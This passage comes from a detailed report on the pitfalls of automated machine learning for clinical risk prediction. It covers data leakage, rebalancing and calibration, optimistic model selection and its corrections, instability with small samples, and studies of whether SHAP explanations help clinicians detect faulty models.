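Roth also classes imputation as a harmless error, but doesn't list a separate experiment for it. If Roth is right, some textbook violations do little harm. For example, in the UK Biobank demonstration of AutoPrognosis, the researchers filled in missing values before cross-validation. This is technically leakage, but it is unlikely to have mattered in such a large dataset.

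Choosing variables before splitting the data into training and test sets is riskier with small clinical datasets, where it could noticeably inflate the results. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* reviewed 40 studies, many with only a few hundred patients. Of the 40, 24 chose variables with LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. A finished table doesn't show how someone filled in missing values or chose the columns, so software can't detect errors in these steps afterwards. It can prevent them by doing both steps itself, separately in each round of cross-validation.

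### Labels that record care instead of disease

A team might define kidney failure as starting dialysis, because dialysis is easy to find in the records. Patients who decline dialysis would count as healthy, and the model would partly predict who accepts treatment.

Coders assign billing codes for reimbursement, so the codes can overstate or understate disease, and they usually don't show when it began. Albu and colleagues also give the example of delirium, which staff may check for consistently after surgery but only occasionally in other patients. A model trained on those records would partly learn where staff check for delirium.

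Researchers have to construct some outcomes from the records. In the children's intensive care database that Ganatra and colleagues reviewed, the same child might count as having sepsis under one version of the official criteria but not another, because the criteria changed while the hospital was collecting the data. Acute kidney injury is defined by a change from the child's normal creatinine level, but most of these children arrived without an earlier measurement.

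Software sees only a column of ones and zeros, so finding these errors takes someone who knows how staff make and record the diagnosis.

### The wrong patients

A cardiology team that wants to predict complications from the moment of admission may select its patients by discharge diagnosis, which nobody knows for certain at admission. Albu and colleagues recommend selecting patients by information available at the first prediction, such as the reason for admission. They also warn against excluding patients who later died, since a clinic can't exclude them in advance.

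Leaving out difficult cases also makes a model look better. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research on autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Researchers can also leave out patients by accident. If one ward's system uses "central catheter" and another's uses "central venous catheter", a search for one phrase misses the other ward's patients.

Users can rarely tell from the table which patients are missing, but the event rate can provide a clue. One of the catheter studies had 521 infections among 1,042 patients because the researchers had selected equal numbers with and without an infection. Infection rates in the other studies in the review ranged from 1.3% to 24.7%. Software could display the event rate and prompt the user to compare it with the clinic's, but the user would need to know the clinic's rate.

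### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, the published version of their survey. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals come from other researchers' reviews, many of which were done to find errors, so they don't show how common leakage is overall. The medical reviews on the list differ widely, with one finding problems in 21 of 24 papers and another in 3 of 15.

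Ramadan and colleagues give a more useful rate for one error. Among 92 studies that predicted an outcome during a hospital stay, 37 (40%) used diagnostic codes from the same stay. All 92 studies used MIMIC, a public database whose documentation warns against using the codes this way. They suspect the error is no less common in studies that use private hospital data, but couldn't test this.

*High-Recall Biomedical Language Models for Radiation Oncology Evidence Synthesis* reports a much lower figure, with confirmed leakage in only one of 38 studies of radiotherapy complications. Several of the others were published with too little detail to tell whether leakage had occurred. Leakage is clearly common in some areas of medicine, but the measured rate depends heavily on how much of each analysis a reviewer can see.

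Most of this evidence comes from researchers, who presumably know more about modelling than a first-time AutoML user. Saveliev and colleagues added a leakage check to CliMB after clinicians had regularly overlooked the problem.

### Rebalancing rare events

A model can achieve high accuracy on a rare event by predicting that nobody will have it, so some tools have an option to rebalance the training data. Undersampling removes records of patients without the event until the two groups are the same size, and oversampling duplicates records of patients who had it. SMOTE, a popular form of oversampling, instead creates artificial patients whose values lie between those of similar real patients.

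A model trained on rebalanced data learns the event rate of that data. Rebalancing from 5% to 50% raises the odds of an event from 1:19 to 1:1, so an otherwise correct model will overstate every patient's odds by a factor of 19.

| True risk | Predicted risk after rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 83% |

The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a clinic that treats everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10% would now treat anyone whose true risk is above about 0.6%.

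If $q$ is the model's prediction, $\pi$ is the real event rate and $\pi_s$ is the rate in the rebalanced data, the corrected risk $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

In this example, the last fraction is 1/19. A prediction of 68% has odds of about 2.11, and dividing by 19 gives odds of 0.111, which is a risk of 10%.

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested rebalancing on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. Rebalancing typically lowered AUROC by 0.01 or less, but it usually made calibration worse. In one dataset, from an American health survey, 4% of adults had undiagnosed diabetes. Undersampling left AutoGluon's AUROC at 0.84 but moved its calibration intercept, which should be zero, from 0.20 to −3.51, so its predicted odds were about 33 times too high. Raising the share of cases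 from 4% to 50% would by itself multiply the odds by 24, which accounts for most of the error.

On the same data, SMOTE reduced AutoGluon's AUROC to 0.73, while XGBoost's fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A likely reason is that AutoGluon compared its candidate models partly on the artificial patients SMOTE created, which closely resemble the real ones used in training. XGBoost did not have this extra layer of model selection.

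Undersampling clearly improved ranking in one dataset of 3.7 million blood-sugar readings from intensive care, raising the AUROC for predicting low blood sugar from 0.88 to 0.91. But the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the formula above works for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because the artificial patients it adds also change how the variables relate to the outcome. Recalibration, which adjusts the predictions to match outcomes in a separate set of patients, did work, cutting the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 6.1 to 2.1 percentage points. But Liu used only five public datasets, few of them medical, and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) cites simulations in which recalibration couldn't always repair the damage.

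It is usually better not to rebalance. A clinic that wants to catch more cases can lower the cut-off instead. In the example with a 5% event rate, a cut-off of 5% on the original model selects the same patients as a cut-off of 50% on the rebalanced one, and the predicted risks remain correct. Many researchers would not have noticed that rebalancing distorts these risks, since none of the 71 empirical studies analysed in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports a calibration measure.

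Anyone who does oversample must split the data first. Otherwise, copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and the test data.

### Safeguards that platforms can build in

A platform can prevent some of these errors by requiring information that the table lacks. Bao and colleagues' checker requires a stated prediction time and a record of when each column becomes available. A column calculated from several others counts as available only once all of them are, and a column with no stated source fails the check. When the two older AI agents received the checker's feedback and could revise their models, neither used a column that became available after the prediction time in any of ten runs.

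The checker's results are only as reliable as its timing records, and independent clinical experts haven't yet validated the ones in the study. It is also a research tool. The workflows described earlier for SageMaker Canvas and Francois and colleagues' platform include choosing a target column but not entering a prediction time.

| Safeguard | Tool that has it | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
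| Prediction time checked against each column | Bao and colleagues' checker | Supply the correct timing |
| Leakage check during a guided analysis | CliMB | Say when staff record each variable |
| Splits by patient | AutoGluon 1.6 | Declare which rows belong together |
| Check for overlap between training and validation data | Agentomics | Find late columns and bad labels |
| Leakage diagnostics in R | *bioLeak* (2026) | Write code and interpret the results |
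| Leakage warnings in a code editor | *LeakageDetector* (2025) | Write the analysis in Python |

The last two are little help to someone who chose a no-code platform to avoid programming.

Fitting every processing step inside each fold is the easiest safeguard to automate. A tool that searches over whole pipelines, as AutoPrognosis does, can refit the steps that fill in missing values and condense variables in each fold. This safeguard fails if the user fills in missing values or picks the "significant" variables in a spreadsheet before uploading the table.

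Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the prediction time in advance, checking when each variable becomes known, and publishing a short statement of those timings with the model. This is a lot of work for a table with 109 variables, as in the UK Biobank example. A clinician may not be able to do it alone, since a laboratory result can have one time for the blood sample and another for its arrival in the record. Even if the software has replaced the data scientist, the clinician may therefore still need help from the person who runs the hospital's database.

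## Why the best of many models looks better than it is

An AutoML platform scores its candidate models on patients from the user's table and keeps the one with the best score. Part of any score is luck, because a model can happen to suit the patients used for scoring. Picking the top score favours lucky models as well as good ones, and the luck doesn't carry over to new patients, so the top score tends to overstate how well the chosen model will perform on them. This is called selection optimism, and it occurs even when the table contains no leakage and the user makes no mistake.

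### Twenty equally good models

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true AUROC of 0.75, so it makes no difference which one the platform picks. The validation set has 500 patients, of whom 100 had the event and 400 did not. With that many patients, the standard error of each measured AUROC is about 0.03. Some candidates will score 0.72 and others 0.78, and the platform reports the highest. If the errors follow a normal curve, the expected highest score is

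$$E[\max] = A + e_n\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $A$ is the true AUROC, $\sigma$ is the standard error and $\rho$ is the correlation between the candidates' errors. The number $e_n$ is the expected largest value in $n$ independent draws from a standard normal curve, which is 1.87 for 20 draws and 2.51 for 100. With independent errors, the best of 20 candidates is expected to score 0.81 and the best of 100 to score 0.83. All of them would still score about 0.75 on new patients.

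Real candidates' scores are correlated because the models learn from the same patients and tend to mispredict the same ones. Luck that raises or lowers all the scores together gives no candidate an advantage over the others. At a correlation of 0.8, the best of 20 candidates scores about 0.78.

The table repeats the calculation with a quarter as many patients and with four times as many.

| Patients with and without the event | Standard error | Best of 20 | Best of 100 | Best of 20, correlated at 0.8 |
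|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 0.060 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 100 and 400 | 0.030 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 400 and 1,600 | 0.015 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Quadrupling the number of patients halves the standard error and therefore the optimism. Trying five times as many candidate models increases the optimism by much less than most people would guess.

The optimism also shrinks if one candidate is much better than the rest, because it will then win regardless of chance. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) prove in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* that the optimism can't be negative on average, because the expected value of the highest score is at least as large as the highest expected score. They also point out that cross-validation slightly understates the performance of a final model trained on all the patients, because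 it trains each candidate on only some of them (90% in ten-fold cross-validation). With few patients and many candidates, the optimism is usually larger than this understatement.

### How large the gap is in practice

In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated datasets of 40 imaginary patients with 6,000 random gene measurements each, and labelled half the patients as one class and half as the other. Because the measurements were random, no classifier could do better than a coin toss on new patients. Yet when they used cross-validation to tune the two settings of a support vector machine, the estimated error for the best settings was below 30% in 38% of the datasets.

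Tsamardinos and colleagues searched 610 pipelines on nine real datasets. The best pipeline's cross-validated AUROC was too high in samples of up to 100 and close to correct in samples of 500.

In *Just Add Data*, Tsamardinos, Charonyktakis and colleagues (2022) tested complete AutoML tools on 360 datasets of molecular measurements. They split each dataset in half, ran the tools on one half and checked the winning models on the other. Auto-sklearn overstated AUROC by a median of 0.035 and TPOT by 0.024. These medians are small partly because many of the tasks were easy, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.98 can be overstated by at most 0.02. On the 196 harder analyses, auto-sklearn's median overstatement was 0.25, so a model with a reported AUROC of 0.75 could be no better than chance.

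The makers of JADBio, the no-code platform that corrects for selection, ran the comparison using 2021 software. Molecular datasets are also an extreme case, with few patients and thousands of columns. Selection would inflate the performance estimate much less in a table of 5,000 patients and 20 ordinary variables.

An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean that the platform chose the wrong model. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven large benchmark studies. Of the runs in which tuning had at some point improved on the starting settings by more than a negligible amount, about 60% ended with the best settings they had found. In about 10%, the search went on to pick settings that did worse on new data than the starting ones.

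In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. They found that ordinary cross-validation usually picks an algorithm about as good as the more careful nested method would, if the algorithms have few settings to tune. The platform's choice of model is therefore usually reasonable, and the score it reports for that model is the bigger problem.

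### Four ways to correct the score

The computation each remedy requires depends on the size of the search. The counts below assume 100 candidates and ten-fold cross-validation, so the search alone trains 1,001 models, including a final one fitted to all the patients.

The simplest remedy is to set aside perhaps a fifth of the patients before development and test only the winning model on them. This takes almost no extra computing, but it leaves fewer patients for development, and the test set is often too small for a precise estimate. For the haemorrhage model that Hegde and colleagues tested on 111 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC, calculated with a standard formula, is roughly 0.79 to 0.93.

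Nested cross-validation avoids giving up patients by treating the whole search as part of the training:

1. Split the patients into ten groups and set one aside.
2. Run the entire search, including its own cross-validation, on the other nine groups.
3. Test the winner on the group that was set aside.
4. Repeat this for each group and average the ten results.
5. Run the search once more on everyone to produce the model for use.

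This trains 10,011 models, about ten times as many as the search alone. The ten rounds may pick different winners, so their average describes how well the search procedure tends to do with this much data, not how well one particular model performs. In Varma and Simon's experiments, this average came very close to the error on independent data.

Tsamardinos and colleagues devised bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation (BBC-CV) to get a similar estimate without the extra training. It uses a grid that ordinary cross-validation already produces, with one row per patient and one column per candidate. Each cell holds the candidate's prediction for that patient from the round when the patient was left out of the training data.

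1. Draw rows at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original grid. On average, this includes about 63% of the patients, some of them more than once.
2. Find the candidate with the best score on the drawn rows.
3. Score that candidate on the patients who were not drawn.
4. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and average the scores.

The patients used for scoring in step 3 were not used to choose the winner, so a lucky choice does not inflate the score. The method trains no new models and produces a confidence interval. In simulations, its estimates of classification accuracy were on average 0.013 lower than those of nested cross-validation, and therefore more cautious.

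In *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024) checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUROC. When they bootstrapped only the winning model's predictions, ignoring that it had been chosen as the best of many, between 28% and 90% of the intervals did, depending on the dataset. With BBC-CV, 92% to 100% did. Most of the researchers also work for JADBio's maker, but they have published the code and results.

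BBC-CV repeats only the final choice among the candidates, so Paraschakis and colleagues can justify it only for searches that fix their candidates in advance. This matters for AutoML because Bayesian optimisation, the default in AutoPrognosis, selects new candidates based on earlier scores. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimisation produced more inflated performance estimates than random search, although its models performed slightly better on new data.

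Bootstrapping the whole search also works in this case. The software draws patients with replacement, runs the complete search on them, and tests the winner on the patients left out. Repeating this for 200 bootstrap samples requires training about 201,000 models. The inner cross-validation must keep copies of the same patient in the same fold. The procedure takes too long if each search runs for four hours, but it is practical for a search that takes a minute.

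| Method | Models trained | Patients given up | Corrects an adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected cross-validation | 1,001 | None | No |
| Untouched test set | 1,001 | About a fifth | Yes |
| Nested cross-validation | 10,011 | None | Yes |
| BBC-CV | 1,001 | None | Uncertain |
| Bootstrapping the whole search | About 201,000 | None | Yes |

JADBio applies BBC-CV by default. In the 2021 comparison, TPOT, GAMA and AutoPrognosis estimated performance with the best model's uncorrected cross-validation score, and auto-sklearn used a single held-out set that had also helped to choose the model. Users of those versions needed a test set of their own. Agentomics enforces an untouched test set. AutoBioLearn, the package by Moreira and colleagues, sets aside 30% of the patients for testing by default, but it then displays the results of all the algorithms side by side. A user who picks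 the best one has used the test set to choose the model.

### Running the platform again

A test set protects against selection bias only if nobody uses it to choose a model. Suppose the test set has 100 patients, 20 of whom had the event. The user gets a disappointing AUROC, drops two columns and runs the platform again, then allows a longer search and runs it a third time. If the user continues to ten runs, the true AUROC stays at 0.75, and the runs' test scores are correlated at 0.8, the best score will be about 0.80 on average. This happens even though the platform never uses the test patients in its searches, because the user chooses between runs by their test scores.

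Hegde and colleagues mention that training repeatedly on the same data gave different ROC curves, though the differences were small. Someone who reruns the software until the curve looks good is also selecting among models, even if they change nothing between runs.

Machine-learning researchers often tune models on the test set deliberately, and recent evidence suggests that this does less harm than textbooks imply. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and text benchmarks. Choosing among 30 settings by their test scores inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but often by less than the ordinary variation between data splits. The ranking of the models hardly changed when the settings for every model were chosen this way.

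That is somewhat reassuring for a researcher comparing algorithms on thousands of examples, but less so for a clinic, which needs to know how good one model is and may have only 20 events to test it on. The user in the example should report all ten test results, or treat the old test set as validation data and test the chosen model on new patients. A colleague could also keep the test outcomes hidden and release only one score.

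### What an AUROC leaderboard leaves out

Many platforms rank candidate models by a single measure, often AUROC, so a model that doubles everyone's predicted risk can rank first. The four corrections don't fix this, because they only improve the estimate of whichever measure the platform uses.

Ranking by log loss is safer. Log loss is the average of $-\ln(p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each patient's actual outcome, and lower is better. For the ten imaginary patients in the first section, the log loss is 0.37 for the original predictions and 0.33 for the halved ones, so a leaderboard based on log loss would rank the halved predictions, which have the correct average, above the originals.

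The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, ran AutoGluon and H2O on 28 general datasets. AutoGluon had the better AUROC on 18 of them, but H2O had the better recall (the share of events correctly flagged) on 25.

A model can rank patients well by risk and still underestimate that risk. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compares 19 ways of predicting cardiovascular disease in 3.6 million English patients, with C-statistics of about 0.87. Models that counted patients who left the records early as free of disease, as a simple yes/no outcome column does, substantially underestimated the risk.

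### Equal scores and different risks

The same study compared different models' predictions for the same patients. Patients with a predicted risk of about 10% on QRISK3, an established British score, had predicted risks of 2.9% to 9.2% with a random forest and 2.4% to 7.2% with a neural network. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below 7.5% with another model. Some of this disagreement comes from mishandling incomplete follow-up, so not all of it is between equally defensible models.

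Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, removed that complication by using one method throughout. They used penalised logistic regression to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack from eight variables, with trial data on 40,830 patients. Then they repeated the analysis with a random 500 of those patients, 35 of whom had died. In each case they refitted the model on hundreds of bootstrap samples to see how slightly different data might have changed the results.

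| | All 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| C-statistic of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Range of predictions for a patient given a 20% risk | 15% to 25% | About 0% to 80% |
| Average change in a patient's predicted risk | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Largest average change for any patient | 2.7 points | 14 points |

The small model looks slightly better by its C-statistic, which stayed between 0.77 and 0.82 in 95% of the refitted versions. Errors for individual patients largely cancel out in a measure that covers everyone, but they can change whether a patient is treated. If a clinic treated people with a risk of 10% or more, some patients with an original prediction of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below that threshold in a refitted model.

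This experiment did not search across algorithms. An AutoML run on the same 500 patients could also select a different algorithm each time. Averaging several models in an ensemble reduces the instability, but Riley and colleagues stress that some remains.

An unstable model can still be useful. If the treatment threshold is 5%, the decision is the same whether a patient's risk is 30% or 90%, and a score may prevent illness across a population even if it is unreliable for many individuals. But a doctor discussing risk with one patient needs more than a score that is useful across a population. Riley argues in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that models should report the uncertainty of each person's risk as well as a single figure.

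Explanations vary too, as the SHAP rankings of the 50 breast cancer models did. Woźnica and colleagues checked for this in AutoML runs by comparing all the models that scored nearly as well as the winner. AutoGluon's models mostly agreed on at least one of the most important variables, but H2O's often did not. The researchers measured importance mainly by shuffling a variable's values and seeing how much performance fell, rather than with SHAP. They also limited H2O to 20 models because the server ran out of memory, so the difference between the packages may partly reflect the set-up.

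When an AutoML platform produces many models, someone can pick one that scores close to the best because its explanation chart supports a favoured theory, a practice called "x-hacking". A clinician could do this innocently by preferring the model whose top variables look medically sensible.

Showing several models' explanations would make the disagreement visible. *Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing*, a study of mental health in Indian informal settlements, compares the SHAP rankings of the three best tree-based models for each outcome. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) proposes averaging each variable's effect curve across all the models that perform almost as well as the best one, with an interval to show how much the curves differ. AutoBioLearn's averaged SHAP charts are steadier but can hide the disagreement unless the user also looks at the separate runs.

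### How many patients a search needs

Most of these problems shrink as the dataset grows, so the number of patients deserves a calculation before anyone opens the software. Riley and colleagues use sample-size criteria for regression models that limit overfitting and require a precise estimate of the overall event rate. In the heart attack example, the strictest criterion is that the model's effects should need shrinking by no more than 10% to fit new patients. The required number is

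$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln\left(1 - R^2_{CS}/S\right)}$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is 0.9 for a shrinkage of 10%, and $R^2_{CS}$ is the Cox–Snell measure of how much of the outcome the model explains. The heart attack model has an $R^2_{CS}$ of about 0.083, so each parameter needs about 103 patients. Since 7% of patients died, that is about seven deaths per parameter, the minimum that Riley and colleagues give. Eight parameters need about 820 patients, so the sample of 500 was too small even for a plain regression.

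The count includes every parameter the modeller considered, even those left out of the final model. A curve for age or an interaction between two variables adds parameters. With 30 parameters, the heart attack model would need about 3,100 patients. The 250 rows that Amazon's Canvas accepts would be enough for two parameters.

Nobody can count the parameters of a search over boosted trees and neural networks in this way. The regression figure is best treated as a minimum, since flexible algorithms can fit more of the quirks in a small dataset. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, found considerable instability in both regression and machine-learning models built from small datasets, which showed up as poor calibration in new patients. For random forests, the instability depended heavily on how they tuned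 the number and depth of the trees. Splitting the data into training and test sets made instability worse, which is another drawback of keeping a test set untouched.

A clinician with 300 patients and 20 events would therefore do better to test an existing score, or fit a regression with two or three well-chosen variables, than to start a large model search. Before training, a platform could calculate the required sample size from the event rate and the number of columns, and warn the user if the dataset is too small.

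### What a logged search makes possible

Human analysts select among models too. An analyst may spend a month trying different variables, cut-offs and algorithms, then report the last model as though it were the only one. Nobody can repeat that search inside each fold of a nested cross-validation, because many of the choices depended on what the analyst noticed along the way. BBC-CV isn't possible either without the predictions of the abandoned models.

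Software can repeat its own search exactly and keep every candidate's predictions. In one demonstration, JADBio searched for a model to detect colorectal cancer from the gut microbes of Chinese patients and healthy volunteers. It tried 3,179 pipelines in 44 minutes and listed them all in its report. For a model limited to a small set of microbes, the uncorrected AUROC was 0.862 and the corrected one 0.845. An analyst with no record of the failed attempts could not have calculated the corrected figure. In a separate German group, the model scored 0.834. A single example can't establish that the correction is accurate, and all three figures lie within the confidence interval.

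AutoML platforms can log every model they try and use that record to correct the winner's score, which is an advantage over manual modelling. Many tools still report the uncorrected score. Even JADBio's correction covers only the choices made within one run. If a user uploads the same table six times with different outcome definitions and picks the best result, the correction doesn't account for that choice. A platform could also record those uploads and show the number of runs beside the AUROC.

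## Whether explanations help people catch a bad model

AutoPrognosis includes explanation methods partly as a safety check. A model may have learned a pattern that exists only in its training data, or its accuracy may come from data leakage. Imrie and colleagues write that users can "debug" such a model by looking at what drives its predictions. If this works, a clinician with no statistical training could catch many of the errors that automation misses. The person building the model would look at a chart for the whole dataset, and a doctor or nurse who later receives a prediction would look at a chart for that patient.

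### Faults that a chart can reveal

A SHAP chart would make some faults hard to miss, such as the brain-death codes in Ramadan and colleagues' models of hospital deaths. But leaked variables often look medically sensible. Algeffari and colleagues asked five clinicians to rate the SHAP charts for their model of diabetes remission after weight-loss surgery. The highest average score, 4.60, was for how well the importance of weight regain, body mass index and HbA1c matched clinical experience. Yet weight regain and HbA1c were part of why the model couldn't help a surgeon choose patients. The researchers say these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit.

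Other faults, such as having the same patients in both the training and the test data, don't belong to any one column, so a chart of columns can't show them.

### How the AutoPrognosis team read its own chart

Imrie and colleagues published a SHAP chart of the 20 most important variables in their UK Biobank diabetes model. The chart included HbA1c, waist size and body mass index, which they took as evidence "that the model is acting in a desirable manner". It did not include age or sex, which many diabetes scores use. They suggested that age might matter less because participants were all between 40 and 69 when they enrolled, or because younger people are increasingly developing diabetes. They also noted that diabetes is equally common in men and women in most populations.

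These reasons may be right, but the paper reports no test of them. With 109 variables, the model may also be able to infer age and sex from the rest. The team's lists of strong predictors include cystatin C, a marker of kidney function that tends to rise with age, and sex hormone-binding globulin, which differs between men and women. Refitting the model without such variables would show whether age and sex return to the chart. The researchers counted the expected variables in the model's favour but didn't count the missing ones against it, so it is unclear what chart would have made them doubt the model.

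To demonstrate debugging, they split the participants in half by HbA1c. In the lower half, QDiabetes Model C, which uses HbA1c, had a C-index of 0.735, compared with 0.771 for Model A, which doesn't. They suggest that Model C relies too heavily on HbA1c. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but the check is sensible. However, it only measures performance in a subgroup, which doesn't require an explanation method.

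The team then listed the variables with the largest effects in each half. Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) came first in the low-HbA1c half but wasn't on the list for the other half. The paper doesn't discuss this, although debugging a model should include investigating such oddities. Atrial fibrillation could be a real risk factor, or it could look like one because UK Biobank's follow-up came from hospital records, and people with heart trouble go to hospital more often, where they may be tested for diabetes.

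### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether 11 data scientists at a large technology company could use explanations to find faults in a model. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five participants used SHAP charts, and six used a generalised additive model, the readable kind with one curve per variable. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as a crude method of filling in missing values would. This made predicted income jump at 38.

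| Problem | Participants who noticed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced by the average | 4 |
| Data from 1994 used for predictions today | 10 |
| One type of employer recorded under three names | 1 |
| The same information in two columns | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Too few misclassified examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The questions directed participants to each problem, and any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing it. But participants still found an average of only 2.5 problems, while rating their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant using the additive model saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

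Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important variables appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Overall, about two-thirds of participants leaned towards deploying it. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in the chart for one person, and about 2% could for the chart covering everyone.

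People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP charts, and those who used them were more sceptical of the model when the labels were wrong. This is another reason to use readable models, although the participant who accepted the jump at 38 was using one.

People with more machine-learning experience gave lower deployment ratings, so first-time AutoML users may be more willing to deploy a bad model. A diabetes specialist might spot a mislabelled chart about diabetes immediately, but the study can't show how much such knowledge would help because its participants had no special knowledge of incomes.

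Other experiments also offer little support for using SHAP to detect errors. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, participants did better after seeing charts for cases the model had got wrong. Some of those who improved had complained that the charts lacked information. But six SHAP users said that this material confused them more. AutoML platforms could easily try showing the explanations for a model's worst errors first.

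### Explanations that clinicians like

Much of the research on clinicians measures whether they like or trust explanations, and many model developers don't measure even that. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* acknowledges that clinicians without training may misinterpret its SHAP charts and that the researchers didn't study how clinicians would use them. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a review of 213 studies of AI in cardiology, which found that almost half did not evaluate their explanations and only 11% used feedback from health professionals.

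*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) is one of the more careful studies. Its participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made a decision about each imaginary patient, saw the software's advice and could then change their minds. Each doctor saw six cases with the advice alone, six with a SHAP chart added, and six with both the chart and a written clinical explanation. The order varied between doctors.

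The study measured acceptance as "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the software's. If a surgeon first plans to order two units of blood, the software recommends six, and the surgeon settles on four, the weight is 0.5.

| | Advice alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and a clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 60 | 69 | 73 |
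| Weight of advice, faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, residents (doctors in training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

These are large changes, especially among the senior doctors. But weight of advice rises both when an explanation helps a doctor recognise good advice and when it makes bad advice convincing, so the measure can't distinguish between the two.

Much of the written explanation's extra effect may come from its being text. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students reported understanding and trusting another attribution method more than SHAP. Once the researchers accounted for format, the preference seemed to be mostly for text over charts. This matters for AutoML platforms with a chat assistant, such as the one by Francois and colleagues, because the assistant can write a fluent explanation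 of a leaky model as easily as of a sound one.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three types of explanation among 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. The model predicted whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Attribution charts gave each measurement a score, as SHAP does. Counterfactuals showed which measurements would have to change to bring the risk below a threshold, and rules listed conditions sufficient for the prediction. Participants rated, from −2 to +2, how much they agreed that an explanation had increased their trust. The ratings averaged 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules.

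All five patients in the study were high-risk cases that an expert clinician had checked for realism, so participants had no obvious false alarm to reject. Seeing an attribution chart as an explanation led participants to change the rank of 0.8 variables on average in their own lists of the five most important. Brown and colleagues see this as a useful second opinion, but warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong.

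Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP for its clear graphics. Participants found rules too superficial but valued counterfactuals for suggesting what to do, although a change that lowers the predicted risk won't necessarily help the patient. Everyone discussed the same prediction for the same patient, so this study, too, measured preferences.

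### Whether clinicians reject wrong advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of wrong AI advice, a randomised trial with 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

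*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news report by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which should have been a strong clue that something was wrong.

| Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI | No heatmaps | Heatmaps |
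|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

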